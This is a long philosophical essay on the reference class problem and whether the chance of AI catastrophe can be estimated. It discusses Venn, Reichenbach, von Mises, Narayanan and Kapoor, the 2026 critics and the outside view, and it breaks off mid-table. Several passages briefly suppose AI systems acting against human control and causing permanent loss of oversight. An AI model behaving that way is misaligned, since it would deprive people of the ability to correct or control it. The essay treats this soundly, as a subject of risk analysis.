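# The reference class problem and the probability of AI catastrophe

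## What a reference class is and why the choice of one changes the probability

People often estimate how likely an event is by counting how often the outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. The reference class problem is that any event fits into many such classes, which give different frequencies, and nothing obvious settles which one to use. Philosophers have worked on the problem since the nineteenth century, mostly through examples about illness, insurance and length of life. It also underlies a current argument about whether anyone can put a meaningful number on the chance that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ends human control.

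That argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Critics asked where such a number could come from, and Scribner (2026) wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

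Hubinger gave 10% as a minimum, not a best guess, for the probability that AI will kill all humans within ten years. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which draws on BBC coverage, reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about systems that might soon develop and improve themselves. The figure therefore concerns machines that nobody has built yet. A life insurer can base a customer's chance of dying within ten years on a table of past deaths, but Hubinger has no such table.

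### Base rates, credences and priors

An imaginary car insurer has 100,000 customers, and 5,000 of them make a claim in a year. Those customers are a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The *base rate* is the share of cases in the class in which the outcome occurred, here 5%. If a new driver applies for cover and the insurer's pricing clerk knows nothing else about them, the clerk may adopt a *credence* of 0.05 that the driver will make a claim within a year. A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. If the average claim is £4,000, the expected cost of covering the driver for a year is £200.

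Then the clerk notices that the driver is 22. The insurer has 10,000 customers under 25, and 1,200 of them claimed last year, which is 12%. The expected cost rises to £480 because the clerk has moved the same driver from one class to another.

Philosophers call the step from a base rate to a credence "direct inference". Paul Thorn notes in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* that insurance pricing, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis all rely on it.

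A *prior* is the credence, or spread of credences over several possibilities, that someone holds before considering a given piece of evidence. Suppose half of the under-25s are careful drivers with a 4% yearly chance of a claim, and half are reckless drivers with a 20% chance, which averages to the same 12%. If the new driver gets through a year without claiming, the probability that this driver is careful rises from 50% to about 55% (0.48 divided by 0.88), and the chance of a claim next year falls from 12% to about 11.3%. When evidence is thin, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, and therefore on the reference class used to set it.

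Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies still has to choose a reference class. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) gives the example of a forecaster predicting the next New York Mets game, who can learn from the team's home games, the home games that one pitcher started, or all the games in which one batter appeared. These samples differ in size, and the forecaster has to pick one. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that gives real guidance, not only those based on frequencies.

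### John Smith's several chances of reaching 61

An older example comes from the Victorian logician John Venn, whom *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (Wallmann, 2017) calls the pioneer of reasoning from reference classes. Venn asked how likely an imaginary fifty-year-old, John Smith, was to live to sixty-one. He supposed that eight in ten men aged fifty live eleven more years, which suggests a probability of 0.8. But Smith may also be an Englishman and have tuberculosis of the lungs, and each attribute puts him in another class with its own death rate. If only three in ten fifty-year-olds with the disease lived to sixty-one (an illustrative figure, not Venn's), the same man's chance would be 0.3.

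Venn did give numbers for a variant, which asks whether a thirty-year-old man who lives in India and has cancer will survive another year. Of men aged thirty, 98 in 100 survive the year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 cancer patients. All three rates can be true because each describes a different group. They conflict only when someone tries to derive a single probability for this man from them.

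Venn did not see this as a problem, because he thought probability concerned groups and never individuals. An insurer who sells thousands of policies can accept that, since errors about single customers cancel out. It is less reassuring to someone facing a single event. The philosopher John Pollock answered, in a passage Wallmann quotes, that "all cases are single cases", and that a person who reasons this way every time will tend to get them right. That seems fair for smokers and house fires, but it is harder to rely on for an event that could end the series of cases.

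Venn saw that a class can be too wide or too narrow. John Smith is a vertebrate, but death rates for vertebrates are a poor guide to a fifty-year-old man's chance of dying. He also has a county, a trade and a street, and a class defined by all of these would hold too few people for its death rate to be reliable. Venn advised looking for cases that share as many of Smith's attributes as possible, but narrowing the class only until the loss in numbers outweighs the gain in resemblance.

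### Reichenbach's rule and the Madeira case

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its standard statement in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes his remark that an individual thing or event "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which ...". His rule, which turns Venn's advice into a principle, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

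The rule often works. Wallmann gives the example of Roland, a male Austrian. Of male Austrians, 27.3% smoke, so the probability that Roland smokes is 0.273. Roland is also 32, and 35.7% of male Austrians aged 32 smoke. The second class is inside the first, so under the rule the probability becomes 0.357. The rule is harder to apply if the figure for 32-year-olds is vague, say between 20% and 50%. The narrower class is then more relevant but its figure is less precise, and the word "reliable" in the rule doesn't specify how precise the figure must be.

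The rule also needs to exclude classes that are narrow but useless. The narrowest class to which anything belongs contains only that thing. Its base rate is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which until the outcome occurs. Thorn gives a different kind of example, about a neighbour's dachshund called Flint. The class made up of Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve. But this gives no reason to expect Flint to die young, because whoever built the class chose the other members by their outcome.

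A careful statement of the rule might exclude such classes, but it would not fix the third and best-known failure, in which two legitimate classes overlap and neither contains the other. Venn had already found an example, using figures he admitted were fanciful. In it, nine in ten Englishmen who go to live in Madeira suffer in health, while nine in ten consumptives who go there improve. John Smith is a consumptive Englishman, and his doctor has no figures for consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, so the rule does not settle whether he should go.

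Neither "Englishmen" nor "consumptives" is the narrower class, so Reichenbach's rule can't be used to choose between them. The two rates don't settle the matter either. Suppose there are 1,000 Englishmen and 1,000 consumptives in Madeira, with 100 people in both groups. Each row of this table describes a possible world that fits Venn's figures exactly.

| | 100 consumptive Englishmen | 900 other Englishmen | 900 other consumptives |
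|---|---|---|---|
| World A | all 100 improve | all 900 worsen | 800 improve, 100 worsen |
| World B | all 100 worsen | 100 improve, 800 worsen | all 900 improve |

In both worlds, 900 of the 1,000 Englishmen worsen and 900 of the 1,000 consumptives improve, but the trip cures John Smith in world A and harms him in world B. Knowing how many people belong to both groups can help. If 200 did, exactly 100 of them would have to improve to match these totals. But the doctor has only the two rates, which are consistent with any answer.

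Reichenbach accepted this. Thorn reports that in such cases Reichenbach advised making no judgement about the probability and collecting figures on the overlap instead. This is sensible advice for a traveller to Madeira, since somebody can collect those figures, but it is much less useful to someone who must decide before any case has occurred.

Later writers have still proposed answers. Under a rule of the philosophers Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng, which Wallmann sets out, the probability lies somewhere in the range that the competing classes span. John Smith's chance of improving is then between 0.1 and 0.9, which is hard to dispute but too wide a range to act on easily. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn argues for a single number. His method pairs every Englishman with every consumptive and keeps only the pairs in which both improve or both worsen,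 since John Smith paired with himself must be one of these. Pairs in which both improve make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of the total, and pairs in which both worsen make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The kept pairs split evenly, so John Smith's chance is 0.5. This is a reasonable betting figure for someone who knows nothing more, but it would be the same in world A and world B, so it reflects the doctor's ignorance and carries no information about how consumptive Englishmen fare.

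A real doctor would probably send him, reasoning that the state of a man's lungs matters more to his health than his place of birth. Venn made this point himself, and added that it relies on knowledge the statistics do not contain. The doctor's choice between the reference classes therefore depends on a belief about causes.

### When the problem bites

The reference class problem is usually harmless. Every forecast involves a choice of class, but people rarely notice because one class is plainly the best available or the candidates give similar answers. The problem matters when several classes are equally defensible and their base rates differ widely. If 52% of Englishmen and 55% of consumptives improved in Madeira, the doctor would hardly care which table to use. (Consumptive Englishmen could still improve at a different rate from both groups, but the doctor would want a special reason to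 expect that.) If the figures were 10% and 90%, the doctor's advice would depend on the choice of table.

Self-interest can also influence the choice of reference class. Venn remarked that if an insurance office sold policies for Madeira from both tables, consumptive Englishmen would soon learn to describe themselves as "consumptive" to get the lower premium.

With AI, the choice of reference class depends first on the outcome in question. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" and "catastrophe" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10%–20% chance that AI causes human extinction alongside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates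 may be compatible, because they may describe different events. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction.

*AI catastrophe* here means human extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by AI. Humans could permanently lose control without going extinct. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expected building superintelligence without more robust alignment to mean permanently losing control of it, and that if this happened "most people could die".

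The relevant comparison depends on the outcome. Extinction can be compared with the extinction of other species, and loss of control with cases in which one group permanently lost power to another. An accident that kills many thousands of people can be compared with industrial and nuclear disasters, of which there are many recorded cases. But such an accident falls outside the definition, since humanity would survive it and remain in charge, so the rate of such disasters doesn't answer Hubinger's question, however good the records are.

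Even with the outcome fixed, people commonly propose several different reference classes for the arrival of superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all tasks. These include new technologies, species that met a more capable rival, economic revolutions such as those of farming and industry, and failed prophecies of doom. A class of *failed* prophecies has the outcome built into its definition, so the usable version is all prophecies of doom, whether or not they came true. The other three classes can overlap, since superhuman AI would be a new technology, might be a more capable rival, and might bring an economic revolution. But none of the three contains the others, and there is no recorded case where all three overlap.

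## The case that AI catastrophe has no reference class and so no usable probability

Critics of figures such as Hubinger's 10% start from this gap in the record. They rarely set their argument out step by step, but it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A justified probability needs either a record of similar cases or a reliable theory of how the outcome comes about.
2. No past case shares the features of superhuman AI that matter.
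3. Some past cases match it in part, but nothing singles out one set of partial matches as the right reference class.
4. The partial matches give very different base rates.
5. So a stated probability of AI catastrophe reflects the forecaster's choice of class.

In an invented example, one forecaster lists 500 major new technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, and puts the chance of AI catastrophe close to zero. Another lists 200 species that met a more capable rival, finds that 60 died out, and puts the chance at 30%. Both counted correctly, but the first list has no machine that could outthink its makers, and none of the species on the second designed its own rival. Each forecaster can therefore reject the other's list, and counting more cases would not help either of them defend their own.

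Premise 1 allows a number to rest on theory, while premises 2 to 4 deal only with records. Someone could accept all four and still defend a probability with a good enough theory of how superhuman AI would behave, so the critics also have to show that nobody has such a theory. Premise 2 depends heavily on the words "that matter", but a list of past cases can't show which features of superhuman AI matter. Anyone who rejects the list of technologies because no earlier technology could make plans is relying on a belief about what would cause a catastrophe, much as John Smith's doctor relied on one about lungs and birthplace.

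People who accept some or all of this draw conclusions that vary widely in strength. The strongest is that a single event has no probability. A more moderate one is that people can have credences about AI catastrophe, but any figure is arbitrary. The weakest is that the figures may be somewhat useful, but are too poorly justified for a government to restrict anyone's freedom based on them.

### Von Mises on single events

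Richard von Mises, a mathematician who published his theory of probability in 1919, held that single events have no probability. He defined probability as a property of a *collective*, which is a long sequence of similar events, such as throws of one die. As the sequence grows, the share of sixes must settle towards a fixed value, which is the probability of a six. The share must also settle towards that value in any part of the sequence picked out by a rule that ignores the result of the throw itself, such as every tenth throw or every throw that follows a six. The philosopher Broad (1937) noted in a review that "probability" in von Mises's sense has a meaning only in reference to such sequences.

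Yap's *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now* retells von Mises's main example. Mr X, aged forty, belongs to a group of insured men who have passed a full medical examination, and a fraction of 0.011 of that group died in their forty-first year. Von Mises called it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr X has a probability of 0.011 of dying in the next year. Like John Smith, Mr X belongs to other groups with other death rates. Reichenbach wanted a rule for choosing between such groups, but von Mises, like Venn, held that the probability applies only to the group.

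Nobody can place the arrival of superhuman AI in a long sequence of similar arrivals, so on von Mises's definition the probability that it kills everyone has no meaning. But this argument doesn't need premises 2 to 4, and it applies to any event that can't be placed in such a sequence. It also makes the probability that superhuman AI will be safe meaningless.

Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, points out that the definition rules out far more than von Mises admitted. Von Mises's collectives are infinite, so even a group of a million people has no probability of death. Every real sequence seems to be finite, so no probability statement would have meaning in the real world. Simpler theories that equate probability with actual frequency have a related problem, because they give no probability of heads to a coin that nobody ever tosses. Hájek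 compares this with length, since a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter.

Von Mises might have answered that he was only defining the subject of one science. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he gave the theory's sole aim as describing "mass phenomena and repetitive events". On that reading, his view is mostly a decision about how to use the word "probability". Hubinger's "I personally think" expresses a credence, and people who have to decide what to do about AI will need credences whether or not von Mises would call them probabilities.

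### Whether any figure would be arbitrary

Anyone who allows credences about single events has to explain what makes one credence better than another. Hájek describes a range of answers in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Followers of Bruno de Finetti require only that a person's credences obey the rules of probability and change in the right way when evidence arrives. One person may then start at 0.001 for AI catastrophe and another at 0.9 without either making a mistake. Hájek remarks that this allows states of mind that most people would call crazy.

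The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a stricter standard. He argued that the strength of a person's belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome should generally equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. This standard is sensible, but it again requires a reference class, and there are no cases of superhuman AI to count yet.

The strictest objective Bayesians hold that any body of evidence permits exactly one rational credence in a given claim. On their view, Hubinger's 10% may be wrong, but the evidence still determines a right figure, so the choice isn't arbitrary. A critic who calls every AI figure arbitrary, but not the figures used in car insurance, therefore has to believe that evidence determines a single rational credence for car accidents but not for AI catastrophe.

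It also matters how loosely the evidence constrains the probability. One critic may mean that the evidence rules out 99% but permits anything from 0.1% to 30%, so that a person who settles on 10% has chosen freely within that range. Another may mean that the evidence permits any number. Premises 2 to 4 fit the milder claim better, because partial matches with rates from 0% to 30% give no reason to say 99%. To reach the stronger claim, a critic must also assume that the partial matches carry no information.

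### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers in policy

The most modest conclusion is that governments should not use forecasts of AI risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended it in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. They do not object to AI risk forecasting as an academic activity, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

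Narayanan and Kapoor open with an imaginary forecast. If they announced an 80% probability that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, readers would ask for evidence, because the number alone would give them no reason to believe it. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, since listeners are free to ignore them, but people aren't free to ignore a law. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so an official who acts on a probability must be able to explain to the public where it came from. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, which would harm people and companies who stand to benefit from those models.

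In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases (which they call inductive), by reasoning from a trusted model of the world (deductive), or by asking the sceptic to rely on the forecaster's judgement (subjective).

They concede that there is never a clearly correct reference class, even for car insurance, and that the lack of one for AI is "a matter of degree, not kind". They describe a spectrum of how well past cases predict new ones. Past coin tosses are a very good guide to the next toss. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by about 20% depending on the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. That would move the imaginary insurer's £200 figure for its customer to between £160 and £240. Past cases are a weaker guide to political events, and weaker still to human extinction caused by AI.

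The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran long studies of political forecasting, has argued that even events with no precedent belong to useful reference classes. His example is a Greek exit from the euro. No country had left the currency by 2015, but Tetlock could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. He defends the same approach for surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

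Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these events may be the most unusual in politics, but are far less unusual than extinction by AI. They list the proposed comparisons for AI: the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. They write that none of these provides any information about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties for forecasters.

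This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks naming a class is enough. Tetlock's three descriptions of Grexit also put it in three different classes, and he would need a reason to prefer one. But "none of those tell us anything" is a stronger claim than "a matter of degree". If resemblance comes in degrees, a distant comparison should still be slight evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't explain why it would be no evidence at all. The record of animal extinctions may well bear on what happens to a species *after* a more capable rival appears, even if it has no bearing on whether the rival will appear.

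### Why asteroids have a rate

Their example of deduction comes from a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes announces before a stakeout that the chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can calculate this because he has worked out that the suspect is smashing plaster busts of Napoleon to find a jewel hidden in one of six. Nobody knows which bust holds the jewel, but everything else about the suspect is predictable in the story. In real life, people seldom have a model good enough to calculate a probability this way.

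Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception among threats to humanity, the impact of a large asteroid. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases and extend that pattern to impacts larger than anyone has seen. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

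A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this produces a rate. Suppose impacts with an energy of at least E units occur 1/E times a year. Impacts of 1 unit or more occur about once a year, and impacts of 1,000 units or more about once in a thousand years. If a global catastrophe takes 1,000,000 units, the yearly rate is one in a million, and the chance over a century is about 1 in 10,000. If 100,000 units are enough, the chance over a century is about 1 in 1,000. A sceptic can separately check how quickly frequency falls with energy and how much energy a catastrophe takes, and work out how much an error in either would change the answer.

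So an event that has never happened to humanity can have a well-founded probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on more than the lack of precedent. The asteroid estimate meets premise 1 because small and large impacts come from the same physical process.

The AI Incident Database had collected over 1,600 incidents when Shendruk (2026) described it in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, including a self-driving car that struck a child and a scam that used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister. Plotting such incidents by size and extrapolating to extinction would be meaningful only if extinction had the same causes as scams and road accidents, on a larger scale. People who fear extinction mostly expect it to come from a different process, in which AI systems act against human control.

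*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. Harford sees an advantage in this because people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Such a disaster would still fall short of AI catastrophe, and the project lacks any known relation between small and large AI disasters like the one the asteroid estimate relies on.

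Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the unknowns about AI concern technology and government, which nobody knows how to model in this way. Some researchers had tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it would take about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that this assumption is much shakier than anything in asteroid science, and that even a correct figure would not show whether people could control the AI.

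A reader who commented on the AI as Normal Technology essay added another difference. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one. Forecasters have no such baseline for AI, because AI exists only through human effort, and companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore give different probabilities because they expect different amounts of effort on safety. The reader thought this made the probabilistic approach useless. That seems too strong, since forecasters can state which policies their figures assume, but public estimates often omit those assumptions.

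### Judgement without a record or a model

If neither past cases nor a model can supply a probability, the forecaster can still offer a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that judgement also depends on past cases. A good judge of horses draws on past races even if they can't explain how, so a forecaster with no relevant past cases can only guess. They point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in scored forecasting contests) gave extinction estimates that differed by orders of magnitude.

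A forecaster might answer that a good record on other questions earns some trust. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by returning to the example of aliens. Suppose somebody who has called many elections correctly announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record would persuade almost nobody, because skill at predicting elections gives little reason to expect skill at predicting aliens. The reference class problem therefore arises again for the forecaster's record, since someone has to decide which past forecasts resemble a forecast of AI catastrophe before a record on them can count as evidence. Forecasts of very rare events are also hard to score.

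The alien example makes AI risk estimates look easier to dismiss than they are. A forecaster who announces a landing "without any evidence" deserves distrust for lacking evidence, whether or not there is a reference class. People who estimate AI risk usually do offer reasons, based on how developers train AI systems and how those systems behave, and a sceptic has to show that those reasons are bad. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the reasons that tournament forecasters gave and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would turn out badly. They did find a good deal of speculation, such as a scenario in which an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

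Narayanan and Kapoor also take up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's advice that people assessing risks should allow for the chance that their own assessment is mistaken. They conclude that anyone who follows this advice ends up with a guess, because no model can supply the probability that the model itself is wrong. Estimates of asteroid risk include such a guess too, but the physics leaves little room for it to change the result, whereas the guess may make up most of an estimate of AI risk.

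### How much the policy conclusion depends on the missing class

Small differences in the estimated probability matter to governments because so many lives are at stake. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a 1% estimate is enough to justify drastic measures, such as halting AI development, even though nobody can show it is better founded than 0.01%. They want governments to choose policies that help across the whole range of estimates and are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. They also put the burden of proof on those who call for restrictions.

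They say they see nothing wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who has defended the practice. They object that today's AI risk estimates lack justification, and they allow that this could change, though they don't expect it to. Their position therefore differs greatly from von Mises's. On their account, Anthropic could reasonably use Hubinger's 10% to plan its own research, but they would object if a legislator cited it in support of a ban.

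That position combines a claim about evidence with a principle about government, and a reader may accept one without the other. Every argument for restricting AI could still be made without the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor even call the Center for AI Safety's short public statement on extinction risk "admirably blunt", though they strongly disagree with its substance. They oppose restrictions on the principle that a state may not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who thinks governments must sometimes act on contested judgements, such as whether a neighbour is preparing to invade, could agree that the 10% estimate is poorly founded and still favour restrictions.

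Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the habit of treating it like a separate species. This is slightly at odds with their earlier description of AI extinction as "an event like no other", because a normal technology belongs to a class with many members. The two statements are consistent if the AI they expect is normal and the superintelligence that other people fear would be unique. But then much of the dispute about reference classes is about which kind of AI to expect.

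By November 2026 they had moved closer to the people they criticise about how fast AI is advancing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They announced a research organisation that will use long, open-ended tasks to measure how near this is. In its first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. The organisation's four founding theses concern AI's potential, the slow pace of institutional change, the need to reform institutions, and resilience as a defence against AI risks. None of the four revises the 2024 verdict on probabilities, and resilience fits that verdict well because a government can adopt it without first agreeing on a probability.

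Repeated tests of AI research ability may still matter to the argument. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor named two central unknowns, whether people would develop superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it. The tests provide evidence about the first, but much less about the second.

### The critics of 2026

Hubinger's September 2026 post set off a new round of objections. Many were about motive. Axios reported that people widely saw the post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. Only some critics based their objections on the lack of similar cases.

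*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) relies on this argument most directly. Gold, a software engineer, contrasts AI extinction with the COVID pandemic, when epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks for comparison and well-tested biological mechanisms. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. The earlier outbreaks correspond to the record in premise 1, and the biological mechanisms to the theory. Gold accepts that private credences can help people compare and update their beliefs, but calls it irresponsible to publish one as if evidence supported it, and asks AI researchers to give their warnings without numbers. Gold also notes that Hubinger left college in 2019 and that Coxon had spent three years on training AI models. That may affect how far a reader should trust them, but a forecaster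 with forty years' experience would also have no record of AI extinctions to work from.

Shendruk makes the same contrast with weather forecasts, which rest on physics and centuries of data, and with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of aviation records. AI extinction has no such baseline, so Shendruk calls the 10% "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk also gives the deadline for that 10% as 2030, although Hubinger said within the next decade. The rest of the article is about who gains from the hype and how it distracts from the harm AI does now. Those claims could be true even if the estimate were well founded, just as a fossil-fuel company's motives would not make a climate forecast any better or worse.

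Harford, an economist and columnist, asks what a sensible estimate would look like. Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define the outcome, set a deadline and wait, but that method doesn't help if the outcome is everyone's death. Harford allows that plentiful data can make forecasts useful even for complex systems such as traffic. His main objection, which would hold even if we found an ideal reference class, is that we may be wrong to want a number. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but failed to ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. The forecast didn't help the manufacturer, though it may have been perfectly accurate.

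Others do not argue from the missing reference class. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the real counter-argument concerns framing, not numbers, and blames the AI industry for setting the terms of the debate. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that people quote a risk without defining the hazard, who is exposed to it and what makes them vulnerable. Those definitions have to come before any choice of class, since nobody can look for cases similar to an event that hasn't been described. Benthall then suggests studying the history of people dominating other people, including by technical means, to see how often it succeeded, which in effect proposes a reference class.

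In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) objects that technologists are spreading alarm irresponsibly and outside their expertise. Cantrill, who builds computers for a living, also argues that intelligence alone can't act on the physical world, and that robots able to do so don't seem likely to arrive in time for an extinction within ten years. This is a reason to think the probability is *low*, and so it is evidence against Hubinger's figure. But it assumes that evidence about robots can move the estimate up or down, which is hard to reconcile with the view that any figure is arbitrary.

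The same goes for Cantrill's appeal to Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In terms of probability, an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior. Evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if a claim is true than if it is false raises a prior of one in a million to about 0.1%, and a prior of 10% to about 99%. The maxim therefore helps only once people roughly agree on a prior. Cantrill's is very low, and the natural reason for a low prior is that no earlier technology has killed everyone, which takes past technologies as the reference class.

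Shendruk also uses a reference class, that of past prophecies. After explaining that AI extinction has no baseline, Shendruk remarks that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time, which gives a base rate of zero. That rate had to be zero, because people can look back on prophecies of extinction only if every one of them has failed.

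## The case for forecasting from a chosen class, and the problem of rival choices

Shendruk's remark about failed prophecies is an example of the *outside view*, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases and setting aside the details of the case at hand. Forecasting from those details is the *inside view*. Anyone who takes the outside view of AI has to reject the critics' second premise, that no past case shares the relevant features of superhuman AI. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) gives some reason to distrust that premise. It argues that decision makers have a strong tendency to treat their problems as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. If people usually think their own case is special, the impression that AI is special is only weak evidence that it is.

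### Kahneman's textbook, and the students and shoppers

Kahneman recounts the best-known example, from his own work, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In 1976 he was leading a team designing a course on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft of the textbook, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum design, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% never finished and the rest took between seven and ten years. In the 1993 account quoted in the Less Wrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, Fox added that he could think of no advantage this team had over the others. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years to finish the book, which no school ever used.

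Fox knew about the other teams when he wrote his estimate, but it was as optimistic as everyone else's. He had not connected what he knew about them with the current project.

The team's forecast failed partly because the first chapters were easier than the later ones and the writers were most enthusiastic at the start, so their early pace was a poor guide to the rest. Divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that nobody could have foreseen also held up the work. But other teams had presumably faced similar troubles, and their finishing times already included the delays. The best argument for the outside view is that a base rate reflects causes the forecaster doesn't know about, which a plan can't include.

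It also weakens the appeal to novelty. Nobody had written the textbook that Kahneman's team was working on, but the teams Fox remembered had also built courses from scratch, and they took at least seven years.

Kahneman calls the eight years a fluke and claims only that a "properly chosen" reference class will show roughly where the answer lies. He treats the base rate as a starting point. Someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should start from the city's average for women, then raise the guess on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team.

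Experiments support this for everyday tasks. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but not how long other people's would. They based their predictions on plans and explained away past experience that should have warned them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and the dangers of AI, summarises further results in *Planning Fallacy*. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline. In another study, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished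 three days before, so the detailed planners' predictions were less accurate.

The shopping study shows only that picturing the details made forecasts worse. The student result is stronger, because the students gave the right answer when asked about the past. Jones, a commenter on the discussion site Less Wrong, objects that this may have little to do with forecasting skill. A deadline forces students to hand in whatever they have, and if the faculty announced a week's extension, most of them would take the extra week and again finish a day early. The forecast of one day early would still be correct, but, as Jones's objection shows, it works because students face a deadline each time. If a university abolished deadlines, the record of past assignments would be of little use in predicting when anyone would finish.

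People also seem reluctant to consult a record unless prompted. In two studies of sports forecasts that Kelly (2015) presented, more people backed the team with the better record when they were first asked what would usually happen. The share rose from 75.5% to 78.3% over 35 games, and from 82.5% to 89.9% over 15 games. Forecasters still preferred their predictions about the particular game, although they were more confident in their predictions about what usually happens. In sports, though, a league table makes it clear which record to consult, and there is no such table for AI.

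### Three classes for the same event

The clearest attempts to take the outside view of AI concerned the "singularity", a word people define in different ways. Yudkowsky usually takes it to mean an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design and so gets better at improving it further. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he compares three reference classes for the singularity that lead to incompatible forecasts.

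The Less Wrong blogger taw put belief in the singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". By taw's count, such beliefs have a success rate of 0%, so taw concluded that readers should dismiss this one too. Unlike the record of extinction prophecies, this record could have included successes, since people could have lived to see a new world arrive. But the 0% figure depends on what counts as a new world. Someone in 1750 who predicted that machines would transform ordinary life would have been right, and taw has to exclude that prediction to keep the rate at zero. Yudkowsky replied that people who expected the future to repeat the past had never been right either. Another reader fairly pointed out that people who doubt the singularity are not predicting that nothing will change.

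In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson placed the singularity among past jumps in the growth rate. In his data, growth was fairly steady within each era, then sped up abruptly when the next began.

| Era | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up on the era before |
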